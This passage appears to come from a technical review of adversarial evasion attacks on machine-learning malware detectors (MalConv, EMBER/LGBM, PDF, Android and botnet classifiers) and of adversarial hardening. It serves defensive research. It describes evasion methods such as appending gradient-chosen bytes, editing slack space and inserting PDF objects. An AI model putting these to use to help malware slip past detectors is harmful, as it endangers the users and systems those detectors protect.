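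A simplified detector might record only the share of each of the 256 byte values in a file. If an attacker adds 10,000 zero bytes to a 100,000-byte file that already contains 20,000, the share of zeros rises from 20% to 27.3%, and every other share shrinks by about an eleventh. This one edit changes every feature that wasn't already 0. In a 1,000,000-byte file with the same proportions, the same edit raises the share of zeros only to 20.8%.

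This complicates universal perturbations like those described earlier for network flows. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, can make an image classifier mislabel it. A malware author would find the equivalent very convenient, because it would need computing only once and would then work on each new program. In feature space, the universal change is a fixed vector $\delta$, and its success rate over $N$ malicious files is

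$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[h(\varphi(z_i)+\delta) = \text{benign}\right],$$

where $h$ gives the detector's label and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For real files, the universal change is a fixed sequence of edits $\mathbf{T}$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[h(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z_i))) = \text{benign}\right].$$

The two formulas are almost the same for images but can give very different results for summary features, because the same edit changes each file's vector by a different amount. To raise the share of zeros by 7.3 percentage points in the larger file, the attacker would have to add 100,000 bytes, which would also increase the file size by ten times as much as in the smaller file. A high rate under the first formula, the kind the network-flow studies reported, is therefore weak evidence of a high rate under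 the second.

### Where new bytes can go

MalConv, a neural network from 2017, reads raw bytes. Many studies attack it, partly because Windows files have room for bytes that the program never uses. Ling and colleagues divide a file into headers with loading information, sections with code and data, and unmapped data at the end that Windows doesn't load. An attacker can add bytes at the end without changing the program. Compilers also pad sections to fit fixed block sizes, which leaves unused gaps between sections, known as slack.

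MalConv splits up to 2 MB of the file into windows of 500 bytes and represents each byte by eight numbers, called an embedding. It then applies 128 filters to every window and keeps only the highest value from each filter:

$$p_j = \max_k a_j(w_k), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 128,$$

where $a_j(w_k)$ is the response of filter $j$ to window $k$. The last layers classify the file from these 128 values, so at most 128 of the roughly 4,200 possible windows affect the result.

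Appended bytes create new windows but leave the earlier ones unchanged. They can raise a value $p_j$ but generally can't lower it, unless they replace the padding that fills out a short file. An attacker who only appends bytes must therefore outweigh the evidence in the original program. Slack bytes lie inside existing windows, so changing them can also weaken that evidence.

### How training data changed the result

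In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) attacked three versions of MalConv trained on different data. For each test, they randomly picked 400 malicious files that the detector had caught. Their main attack appends random bytes, calculates the gradient once, and adjusts all the added bytes in a single step. The table gives the share of files that then evaded detection.

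| Bytes added | Equivalent in windows | Trained on about 8,600 files | Trained on 900,000 files (EMBER) | Trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The detector trained on the fewest files was the least accurate (73%, against 89% for the one trained on the most) but looks almost immune to the attack. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a model with more training data learns more about sequences of bytes, which makes a single gradient calculation more useful to the attacker. They expect the attack would work better if it recalculated the gradient after each byte change. If they are right, the 1% success rate is mostly due to a weak attack and is little evidence that the detector is robust.

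A small training set can also exaggerate an attack's success. In another test, Suciu and colleagues appended bytes from the start of benign files to malware. With 10,000 bytes added, the attack worked on 9% of files against the detector with the smallest training set, 2% against the EMBER version and 1% against the one with the largest. They suspect that the detector with the smallest training set had memorised particular benign files.

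Suciu and colleagues sized their smallest dataset to match an earlier study by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, but could not reproduce its results. The earlier study reported up to 15% success from appending random bytes, while Suciu and colleagues found 0% for all three detectors. They also reimplemented its gradient attack, which adjusts the bytes repeatedly, and it never succeeded. One known difference is that Suciu and colleagues padded short files with a special token, as in the original MalConv, while the earlier study used the byte value 0. Suciu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the discrepancy.

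### Files that are too long

An attacker can append any bytes to a file, but MalConv ignores everything beyond its maximum input length of 2 MB. In a sample of 200 malicious files, Suciu and colleagues found that 13% were already longer than that, so appending bytes to them could not change MalConv's output.

The success rates in the table exclude such files, because every file attacked was smaller than 990,000 bytes. That limit leaves room for 10,000 added bytes even in the EMBER version, which reads only the first megabyte. If the 71% rate applied to every file shorter than 2 MB, and the detector caught long and short files equally often, the rate over all detected malware would be about 62% (71% × 87%). The real figure is probably lower, because a longer program has more windows for the added bytes to compete with.

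Changing slack avoids part of this problem, since the bytes are already in the file. Against the detector with the most training data, this method reached 28% success by changing an average of 1,117 of the 1,930 slack bytes available. Against the EMBER version, it reached 15% with 291 of 2,103 bytes changed. At about 1,000 changed bytes, slack gave 27% success against the detector with the most training data, compared with roughly 20% for appended bytes. But an attacker soon runs out of slack and can add many more bytes at the end of the file.

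Later results confirm that the number of bytes poorly predicts success. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) combined both locations and searched for effective bytes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates. With 10,000 bytes, this attack lowered a MalConv model's detection rate from 94.2% to 85.0%, a net loss of about one in ten of the files the model had caught.

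Another version of MalConv classified each 512-byte chunk separately and took a majority vote. Its detection rate fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%. An attacker who adds 10,000 bytes to a 500,000-byte file controls about 20 of the nearly 1,000 votes, so the added bytes seldom change the outcome.

### Rounding to a real byte

Gradient attacks on MalConv face one remaining obstacle even when the attacker can write anything in the chosen place. The gradient applies to the embeddings, which can vary continuously, but a file can contain only 256 different byte values. After moving an embedding to a better point $e'_i$, the attack of Suciu and colleagues replaces it with the nearest real byte:

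$$b_i = \arg\min_{b \in \{0,\dots,255\}} \left\lVert e'_i - E(b) \right\rVert_2,$$

where $E(b)$ is the embedding of byte $b$.

A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Each embedding is a single number, and only three bytes exist, with embeddings 0, 0.4 and 1.0. The file currently contains the byte at 0.4, and the gradient points towards a higher number.

| Intended move | Intended point | Nearest byte | Result |
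|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0.65 | 0.4 | The byte doesn't change |
| +0.35 | 0.75 | 1.0 | The byte moves almost twice as far as intended |

The larger move could help more than expected or overshoot the point where the detector's score is lowest. In eight dimensions, the nearest byte may also lie in a somewhat different direction from the intended point. These errors can add up over thousands of bytes, so an input that evades detection as embeddings may not evade it as a file.

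An attack's success can also depend on when it converts embeddings to bytes. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks* tests one attack that adjusts the embeddings until they evade detection and only then converts them, so a small rounding error can undo the evasion. Kolosnjaji and colleagues converted the embeddings at every iteration, which lets the attack respond to rounding errors. But when Suciu and colleagues tried this method, some bytes cycled through the same values without settling.

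Suciu and colleagues count successes after rounding, so their 71% already includes any loss from it. Measuring that loss separately would require the success rate of the embeddings before rounding. If 80% had evaded at that stage, rounding would have lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. The researchers found that changing the distance measure used to choose the nearest byte made little difference to their single-step attack. This doesn't show that the loss was small, because the attack must choose from the same 256 bytes whichever measure it uses.

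### The same altered files against both detectors

*Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* provides a more recent comparison of raw bytes and summary features. It tests versions of MalConv and LGBM already trained on EMBER on a collection of Windows files dating from 2021 onwards. Before any attack, MalConv caught 62% of the malware and LGBM caught 87%, and they wrongly flagged 1.5% and 1.3% of benign files, respectively.

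The researchers altered files to attack MalConv, then tested the same files on LGBM. Four of the attacks use MalConv's gradients. The fifth, GAMMA, copies sections from benign programs and chooses among them using only the detector's output, so it requires no rounding. The table shows how many more malicious files each detector missed. The counts appear to be net changes, with a negative number where the alterations made malware easier to detect overall.

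| Attack | Change to the file | MalConv | LGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend | Enlarges an obsolete header | 7,951 | 306 |
| Full DOS | Overwrites unused parts of that header | 6,115 | −10 |
| Shift | Inserts bytes before the first section | 3,423 | 41 |
| Padding and slack | Adds bytes at the end and in the gaps | 4,384 | −157 |
| GAMMA | Adds sections from benign programs | 6,857 | 1,266 |

The study's retraining experiment used 13,541 malicious test files. If the attacks started from the same files, MalConv had detected about 8,430 of them, and the counts above imply success rates against it of about 94% for Extend and 81% for GAMMA.

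LGBM missed far fewer of the altered files. For every 100 extra files that MalConv missed, LGBM missed about four extra under Extend and 18 under GAMMA. GAMMA changed the files most, which may be why it did best against LGBM. Overwriting an obsolete header can change several of the windows that MalConv relies on while barely affecting whole-file statistics.

The comparison is unfair to MalConv, though, because the attacks were designed to fool it, not LGBM. Altered files often fail against a detector they were not designed for, even one of the same type. Suciu and colleagues took files that had evaded one version of MalConv and tested them on another version trained on different data, and at most 2 of 400 evaded it. Their single-step attack may transfer unusually badly, but the result shows that even a detector without summary features can resist files designed to fool another detector. An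 attack aimed directly at LGBM might have done much better.

There is little sign that the alterations broke the malware. The researchers ran ten randomly chosen altered files from each attack in VirusTotal's sandbox, an isolated environment for suspicious programs, and all 50 ran correctly. With only ten files per attack, though, the 95% interval for each success rate is roughly 72% to 100%, and running correctly is a less demanding test than the comparison of function calls in the Android retest. The researchers rely mainly on the argument that the edits avoid parts of the file that affect its behaviour. That argument is stronger here than for transplanted Android code, because most of the edits add data but no instructions.

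### Thirty detectors under one set of rules

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows detectors trained on the same data. It includes attacks on every model, so its results don't depend only on files designed to fool MalConv. It measures how the detection rate falls as an attack changes more bytes, from a handful up to several megabytes, and combines the results into one robustness score.

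Ponte and colleagues conclude that detectors using EMBER's summary features resist attacks better than most deep networks that read raw bytes. Their conclusion supports the pattern in the 2024 results and makes Suciu and colleagues' success rates mainly of historical interest, since those rates come from simple attacks on one early design.

However, small edits should have less effect on classifiers that use summary features, so measuring attacks by the number of bytes changed may favour those classifiers. In the example above, adding 10,000 bytes to a million-byte file changed the share of zeros by less than one percentage point. Against MalConv, the same number of bytes fills 20 windows, any of which can change the classification. But, as with Sec-SVM, an attacker who can automatically copy a megabyte of benign content has little reason to stop at 10,000 bytes.

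### Closeness as a predictor

These experiments count finished files, so they don't directly measure how much a feature-space result would overstate success. If we assume that an attack free to change any feature would nearly always evade either kind of detector, the gap is roughly the share of real files the detector still catches. On that assumption, the 2024 results suggest a larger gap for LGBM than for MalConv, as expected, although the choice of target explains some of the difference.

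But the gap for MalConv alone would range from 29 to 99 percentage points in Suciu and colleagues' tests with 10,000 added bytes, depending on the training data. How closely the detector's input matches the file is therefore a poor predictor of the gap's size. The limits on the feature-space attack matter at least as much. An attack that may change every byte in the program could greatly overstate the 28% success rate that Suciu and colleagues achieved with slack bytes. If the same attack could change only the slack bytes, its embeddings would differ from the finished file only because of rounding.

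The gap between feature-space and realizable attack success can be small even when a detector doesn't read the file directly. DroidBreaker showed this against Drebin with edits that had few unwanted effects. With EMBER's features, an attacker may find no edit that changes the influential features without disturbing others. How independently an attacker can change the influential features probably predicts the gap better than how closely the feature vector resembles the file.

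## Detectors hardened on altered vectors, then attacked with real files

Defenders also use feature-space attacks, in adversarial training. They add altered vectors of known malware to the training data, labelled as malicious, hoping the detector will also catch real altered files. Part of the appeal is speed. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that altering the vector of a Windows program took about 0.002 seconds, while producing a working altered program took about 45 seconds. In tests on PDF, Android and Windows malware and on botnet traffic, detectors hardened this way caught anywhere from none to all of the more realistic attacks.

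### How the test works

Retraining usually runs in rounds. The defender attacks malicious training samples in feature space, adds the altered vectors to the training data, retrains the detector and attacks it again. The process stops when the attack finds no new evading vectors, or after a set number of rounds. Researchers then run a realizable attack on the finished detector and count how many altered files the detector catches.

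They compare the result with another copy of the detector, hardened on the realizable attack itself. Because that copy is tested on the same attack it trained against, it shows roughly what retraining can achieve against that attack. It may do much worse against others.

Let $R_0$ be the share of real altered files that the original detector catches, $R_v$ the share it catches after hardening on vectors, and $R_r$ the share it catches after hardening on real files. The shortfall of the feature-space defence is

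$$R_r - R_v.$$

This is a different quantity from the overstatement of an attack's success. If a feature-space attack succeeds on a share $S$ of the same samples against the original detector, it overstates realizable success by

$$S - (1 - R_0).$$

The shortfall doesn't depend on $S$, and the overstatement doesn't depend on either hardened detector, so neither can stand in for the other.

Any real file that evades the hardened detector has a feature vector that evades it too, according to Pierazzi and colleagues' necessary condition. If the feature-space attack found no such vector, either its rules excluded the vector or its search missed it. The protection may also have failed to carry over from the training files to new ones. In each case, a defender who relied on the feature-space attack would have declared the detector safe too soon.

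### Four PDF detectors and one sandboxed attack

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues hardened detectors of malicious PDF files on altered feature vectors, then attacked them with real files. The final version of the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019.

A PDF consists of objects, such as pages and scripts, that refer to one another. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use only this structure. Each feature records whether the file contains a particular path of references, for example one from the top of the document to a piece of JavaScript. SL2013 uses 6,087 paths, and Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, leaving 961.

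The other two are reimplementations of PDFRate, a detector with 202 features. They use the 135 publicly documented features, which describe the file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R keeps each feature's numeric value, while PDFRate-B records only whether the value is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines.

The realizable attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It keeps the variants with the most promising detector scores and alters them again, for up to 20 generations. A variant counts as a success only if the detector labels it benign and it still behaves maliciously when opened in a sandbox.

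This tests function much better than most feature-space studies could, but only on a selected group of files. The attack's developers had filtered 10,980 malicious PDFs down to 500 whose behaviour the sandbox could detect reliably. Tong and colleagues used 40 of these for retraining and another 100 for testing.

Even a sandboxed attack's reported success rate can be wrong. EvadeML's developers reported that it evaded SL2013 every time. Tong and colleagues found that the code had computed the wrong feature vectors, and after a correction the attack succeeded on 84% of the test files.

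For the feature-space attack, they looked for a vector $x$ that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2,$$

where $f$ is the detector's malicious score, $x_M$ is the original vector and $\lambda$ sets the price of each change. With features of 0 or 1, every change costs exactly $\lambda$. A change that lowers the score by 0.02 is therefore worth making when $\lambda$ is 0.005 but not when it is 0.05. The search adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no change helps, then starts again from other points. It has no rule about which features a working PDF needs.

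The table gives the share of the 100 test files on which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Original | Hardened on EvadeML's files | Hardened on vectors | Hardened on vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R (content) | 2% | 96% | 100% | not tested |
| PDFRate-B (content) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

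Hardening on altered vectors made both structure-based detectors much more robust, but left them well short of what retraining could achieve. EvadeML still succeeded on 38 of 100 files against SL2013 and 30 against Hidost. SL2013 therefore resisted evasion on 62% of files, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 71%, so chance can't explain the gap between this result and the 96% achieved by retraining.

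Hardening PDFRate-R with altered vectors worked at least as well as hardening it with real files. Tong and colleagues conclude that feature-space hardening is effective for content-based detectors, but in this test only the PDFRate-R result supports that conclusion. EvadeML never evaded PDFRate-B, even before hardening, so hardening had nothing to improve. PDFRate-B's resistance surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that inserting or deleting objects easily changes how often a keyword occurs, but can't easily remove every occurrence if the malware needs that keyword.

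Hardening on vectors also made SL2013, Hidost and PDFRate-R catch noticeably less ordinary malware when they were tuned to raise few false alarms. Detectors hardened on EvadeML's files caught almost as much of it as before. That hardening ran for ten rounds with 40 files each, so it added at most 400 examples to a training set of about 10,000.

### Features that malware has to keep

Tong and colleagues suspected that the feature-space attack was removing things a malicious PDF needs. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the PDF's malicious function.

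To find these features, they deleted the objects in each malicious file one at a time and opened the file in the sandbox after each deletion. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, the deleted object's path became a candidate. They then replaced the object with one from a benign file and kept the candidate only if the behaviour disappeared again.

Different malware needs different objects, so they combined the results across files. They dropped a feature, along with any features that depend on it, if at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it. For example, a path that 10 files need is kept if 25 can do without it, but dropped if 30 can.

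This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Some involve JavaScript, and others concern the document's pages or the action that runs when it opens. Ordinary statistical selection doesn't find the same features. A linear model restricted to the eight most useful features for SL2013 included only three of the conserved ones, and it had to keep 510 features before it included all eight.

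They then repeated the feature-space hardening, but did not let the attack change conserved features. This raised SL2013 from 62% to 87% and Hidost from 70% to 100%. It also recovered much of the lost accuracy on ordinary files.

A small example suggests why so few fixed features can matter. Suppose a malicious PDF needs path J, which leads to a script, and paths A and B are common in harmless documents.

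| Vector | J | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary harmless document | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered vector, no rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered vector, J fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the rule that keeps J fixed, the attack produces a vector identical to that of a harmless document, and the defender labels it malicious. The detector then trains on contradictory examples and learns nothing about real altered malware, which would still contain J. With J fixed, the attack produces the vector that a real file would have. This difference would explain both the weaker protection and the lost accuracy, although Tong and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

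More realistic rules didn't always help, however. When the researchers fixed only the features related to JavaScript, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full set, but Hidost fell to 53%, worse than its 70% with no rules. A defender who knows some of what malware must keep can't assume that adding this knowledge to the attack will improve the detector.

A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it isn't a solution because it missed 11% of ordinary malware when set to flag 4% of harmless files.

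### Other attacks on the same PDF detectors

Much of the advantage that the table shows for hardening on EvadeML's files was specific to EvadeML. Tong and colleagues also attacked the detectors in five other ways.

One of these attacks, reverse mimicry, puts malicious code into harmless PDFs. The 376 files used in the test all behaved maliciously in the sandbox, and they evaded most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML. Another attack exploited a bug in how the PDFRate implementation reads keywords. It cut the detection rate of the EvadeML-hardened PDFRate-R to 30%, while both versions of PDFRate hardened on vectors still caught every file. The version of PDFRate-B with fixed conserved features caught 98%, even though the attack had disguised those features.

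The most dramatic comparison deserves less weight because it did not use real PDFs. Against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add, most detectors hardened on EvadeML caught nothing, while those hardened with conserved features caught everything. Tong and colleagues count the attack as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could in principle do by adding objects to a PDF. But they tested only altered vectors, which gave an obvious advantage to detectors trained on altered vectors.

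The real files from reverse mimicry and the keyword attack still show that a realizable attack is only one sample of what attackers can do, and that a detector trained on it can learn patterns specific to that attack. The 34-point shortfall for SL2013 therefore measures how well feature-space hardening prepared the detector for EvadeML specifically, and the ranking of the two defences could reverse against another attack.

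### The 96-point gap on Android

Berger, Dvir and colleagues repeated the experiment on Android apps in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022). They reported that the gap "may increase to 96%", which is correct but is the largest of ten figures.

The researchers tested Drebin, MaMaDroid, and a neural network that uses Drebin's features. MaMaDroid represents an app as a table of probabilities describing how its code moves from one family of functions to another. The researchers hardened each detector on two feature-space attacks: the search from the PDF study, which changes one feature at a time, and random noise that pushes features to their extreme values until the detector makes a mistake. As in the PDF study, they used 40 malicious samples for retraining on real attacks and 100 for testing.

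| Detector | Change to the app | Original | Hardened on real apps | Hardened on searched vectors | Hardened on noisy vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Hides some code features | 65% | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Drebin | Encrypts text strings | 80% | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| Drebin | Disguises all permissions | 42% | 88% | 53% | 55% |
| Drebin | Disguises some permissions | 47% | 84% | 59% | 53% |
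| Neural network | Hides some code features | 77% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Neural network | Encrypts text strings | 84% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Neural network | Disguises all permissions | 61% | 88% | 50% | 62% |
| Neural network | Disguises some permissions | 59% | 81% | 51% | 63% |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code at random | 0% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code using statistics | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

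The percentages are the shares of altered apps the detector caught. For the better of the two feature-space defences in each row, the shortfall ranges from 0 to 96 percentage points, with a median of about 22.

The gaps are widest where the real attack strongly affects features the detector relies on. Drebin weights permissions heavily, so disguising them works well, and random changes to thousands of features seldom resemble this change. Encrypting text often changes few of Drebin's features, so any defence has less to fix.

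The 96-point case also reflects a poor choice of feature-space attack. For MaMaDroid, the search changed one probability at a time in steps of 0.01. But the probabilities of moving out of any one family of functions must add up to 1, so raising one without lowering another produces an impossible vector. The real attack shifts probability from some moves to others. Berger and colleagues say feature-space attacks cannot mimic this, which is probably too strong. Training against an attack that moved probability between features might well have produced a better detector, but they did not test one.

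Hardening on vectors lowered detection in five of the 20 comparisons. Four of the drops came from the search. The largest drop was from 61% to 50%, for the neural network when the attack disguised all permissions. Berger and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples bias the detector towards data it will never receive. Drops of two or three points may be due to chance, since they amount to only two or three apps.

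The larger numbers also vary between comparisons. For the neural network hardened on apps with disguised permissions, one comparison in the paper gives 88% against that attack and another 77%. Small gaps in the table therefore deserve little weight, but the gap for MaMaDroid is far too large to be noise.

Hardening a detector on real apps altered by one attack did not reliably improve its detection of apps altered by another. Hardening on apps with hidden code features raised Drebin's detection of apps with disguised permissions by 33 points but lowered the neural network's by seven.

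### Botnet traffic and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that vectors gave complete protection for botnet traffic and almost none for Windows malware.

The researchers trained a neural network to detect botnet traffic from features of network flows, then hardened it on vectors altered by PGD, which ignored the rules that traffic must follow. They then attacked it with FENCE, which adjusts related features together to keep the vector valid. All of FENCE's vectors satisfied the researchers' rules, and none of PGD's did.

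| Botnet dataset | Original | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |

These are the shares of FENCE's altered botnet flows that the detector caught. FENCE is a constrained feature-space attack, and the researchers knew of no attack on botnet detectors that altered actual traffic. The result therefore shows that a detector trained on invalid vectors can resist valid ones, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would resist altered packets. Neris provides the best evidence, because the Rbot detector was poor even without an attack. Its area under the curve was about 64%, and guessing gives 50%.

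Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked a random forest that detects Windows malware with AIMED, which alters real programs and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. The original detector caught 76.3% of the altered programs, and it caught 95.2% after being retrained on 1,500 programs altered by AIMED.

Hardening the detector on altered vectors barely changed its detection rate. It caught 76.8% after training with PGD and 75.8% after training with MoEvA2, even though MoEvA2's vectors satisfied the stated rules for Windows files. Training with MoEvA2 without those rules gave 75.4%. Using 6,000 altered vectors instead of 1,500 made no difference.

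The researchers explain the contrast by comparing where the attacks move a vector. They measured whether two attacks push it in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They also measured how far an attack moves it, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest harmless example:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered vector and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the detector correctly labels harmless.

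For botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved vectors in similar directions, with average similarity scores from 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, both also made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For Windows malware, all three feature-space attacks had similarity scores of only 0.39 with AIMED. They moved vectors at most about 2% of the distance to the nearest harmless file, while AIMED moved them 42 times that distance on average. As with Sec-SVM's limit on feature weights, a defence built around small changes did not account for an attacker who could make very large ones.

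The evidence seems to support direction better than distance as an explanation. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive, but on two of the three botnet datasets FENCE moved vectors about four times as far, and hardening with PGD still gave complete protection. AIMED's average of 42 on Windows may also come from a few extreme files, with the typical program moving much less. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, but a ratio of distances over so few files cannot have a standard deviation of 629 and MoEvA2's average of 0.02. The two entries were probably swapped, which would make AIMED's standard deviation 629.

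The Windows experiment also put PGD at a disadvantage. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers computed the vectors on a neural network and used them to retrain the forest. Vectors designed to fool one model may be of little use for hardening another.

### The shortfall compared with the overstatement

The table compares the two quantities for some of these detectors. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, a feature-space rate on the same samples could have overstated the realizable rate by at most the difference between the realizable rate and 100%.

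| Detector and attack | Success before hardening | Largest possible overstatement | Shortfall after hardening on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFRate-R, EvadeML | 98% | 2 points | None |
| Hidost, EvadeML | 98% | 2 points | 28 points |
| SL2013, EvadeML | 84% | 16 points | 34 points |
| Drebin, all permissions disguised | 58% | 42 points | 33 points |
| MaMaDroid, code moved using statistics | 100% | 0 points | 96 points |
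| Neris botnet detector, FENCE (vectors only) | 100% | 0 points | None |
| Windows random forest, AIMED | 24% | 76 points | 18 points |

MaMaDroid has the largest shortfall, at 96 points. The real attack had already succeeded on every app against the original detector, so a feature-space success rate could not have overstated the threat to that detector. The gap therefore does not measure how much feature-space attacks exaggerate success.

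Comparing Hidost with PDFRate-R supports the same point under more similar conditions. EvadeML evaded both original detectors on 98 of the same 100 files, but hardening on altered vectors fully protected only PDFRate-R. The outcome depended on whether those vectors carried information about the files EvadeML produces.

### When real files help in training

The failures of hardening on vectors suggest training on real altered files whenever possible. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, first posted in December 2024 and since revised, reported that this approach helps under certain conditions. Its results come from Rubik, a framework that varies the data, features, model type and training settings together.

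They found that realizable examples help a detector keep its accuracy on ordinary apps, which fits the PDF results. The type of model also matters for robustness. A linear model has so little flexibility that adjusting it to new altered examples can undo what it learned from earlier ones, while a more flexible model can accommodate both. Training also worked better with a small number of mostly non-zero features, provided the model and the attack suited each other. That might help explain why training on altered vectors was enough for PDFRate-R, which has 135 numerical features, but not for SL2013, which has thousands of paths that most files lack.

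Rubik also supports the view that direction matters. For binary features, robustness depended mainly on whether training and the real attack changed the same features. The researchers tested this by comparing how often each feature changed during training and during the attack. Training on realizable examples can still leave a detector vulnerable if those examples come from an attack that favours different features, much as training on EvadeML's files left PDF detectors open to reverse mimicry.

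Rubik's researchers found that adding more altered examples can bring a meaningful benefit, and that the ratio of altered to ordinary samples controls the balance between robustness and accuracy. The first finding conflicts with that of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who saw no benefit from using four times as many vectors and concluded that examples that don't help in small numbers never will. Their experiment, with one random forest and at most 6,000 vectors, is too narrow to support that conclusion.

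The training method may also matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened the botnet detector with fresh altered vectors throughout training, but they retrained the Windows detector after adding a fixed set to its training data. The models and attacks also differed, so we can't attribute the contrast between complete protection and none solely to the difference between network traffic and Windows programs.

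The Rubik paper also criticises studies that report only how robust a detector is after hardening, without allowing for how robust it was before. In the Android results, the neural network caught 84% of apps with encrypted strings both before any hardening and after training on such apps. The second figure alone would make the defence look fairly successful.
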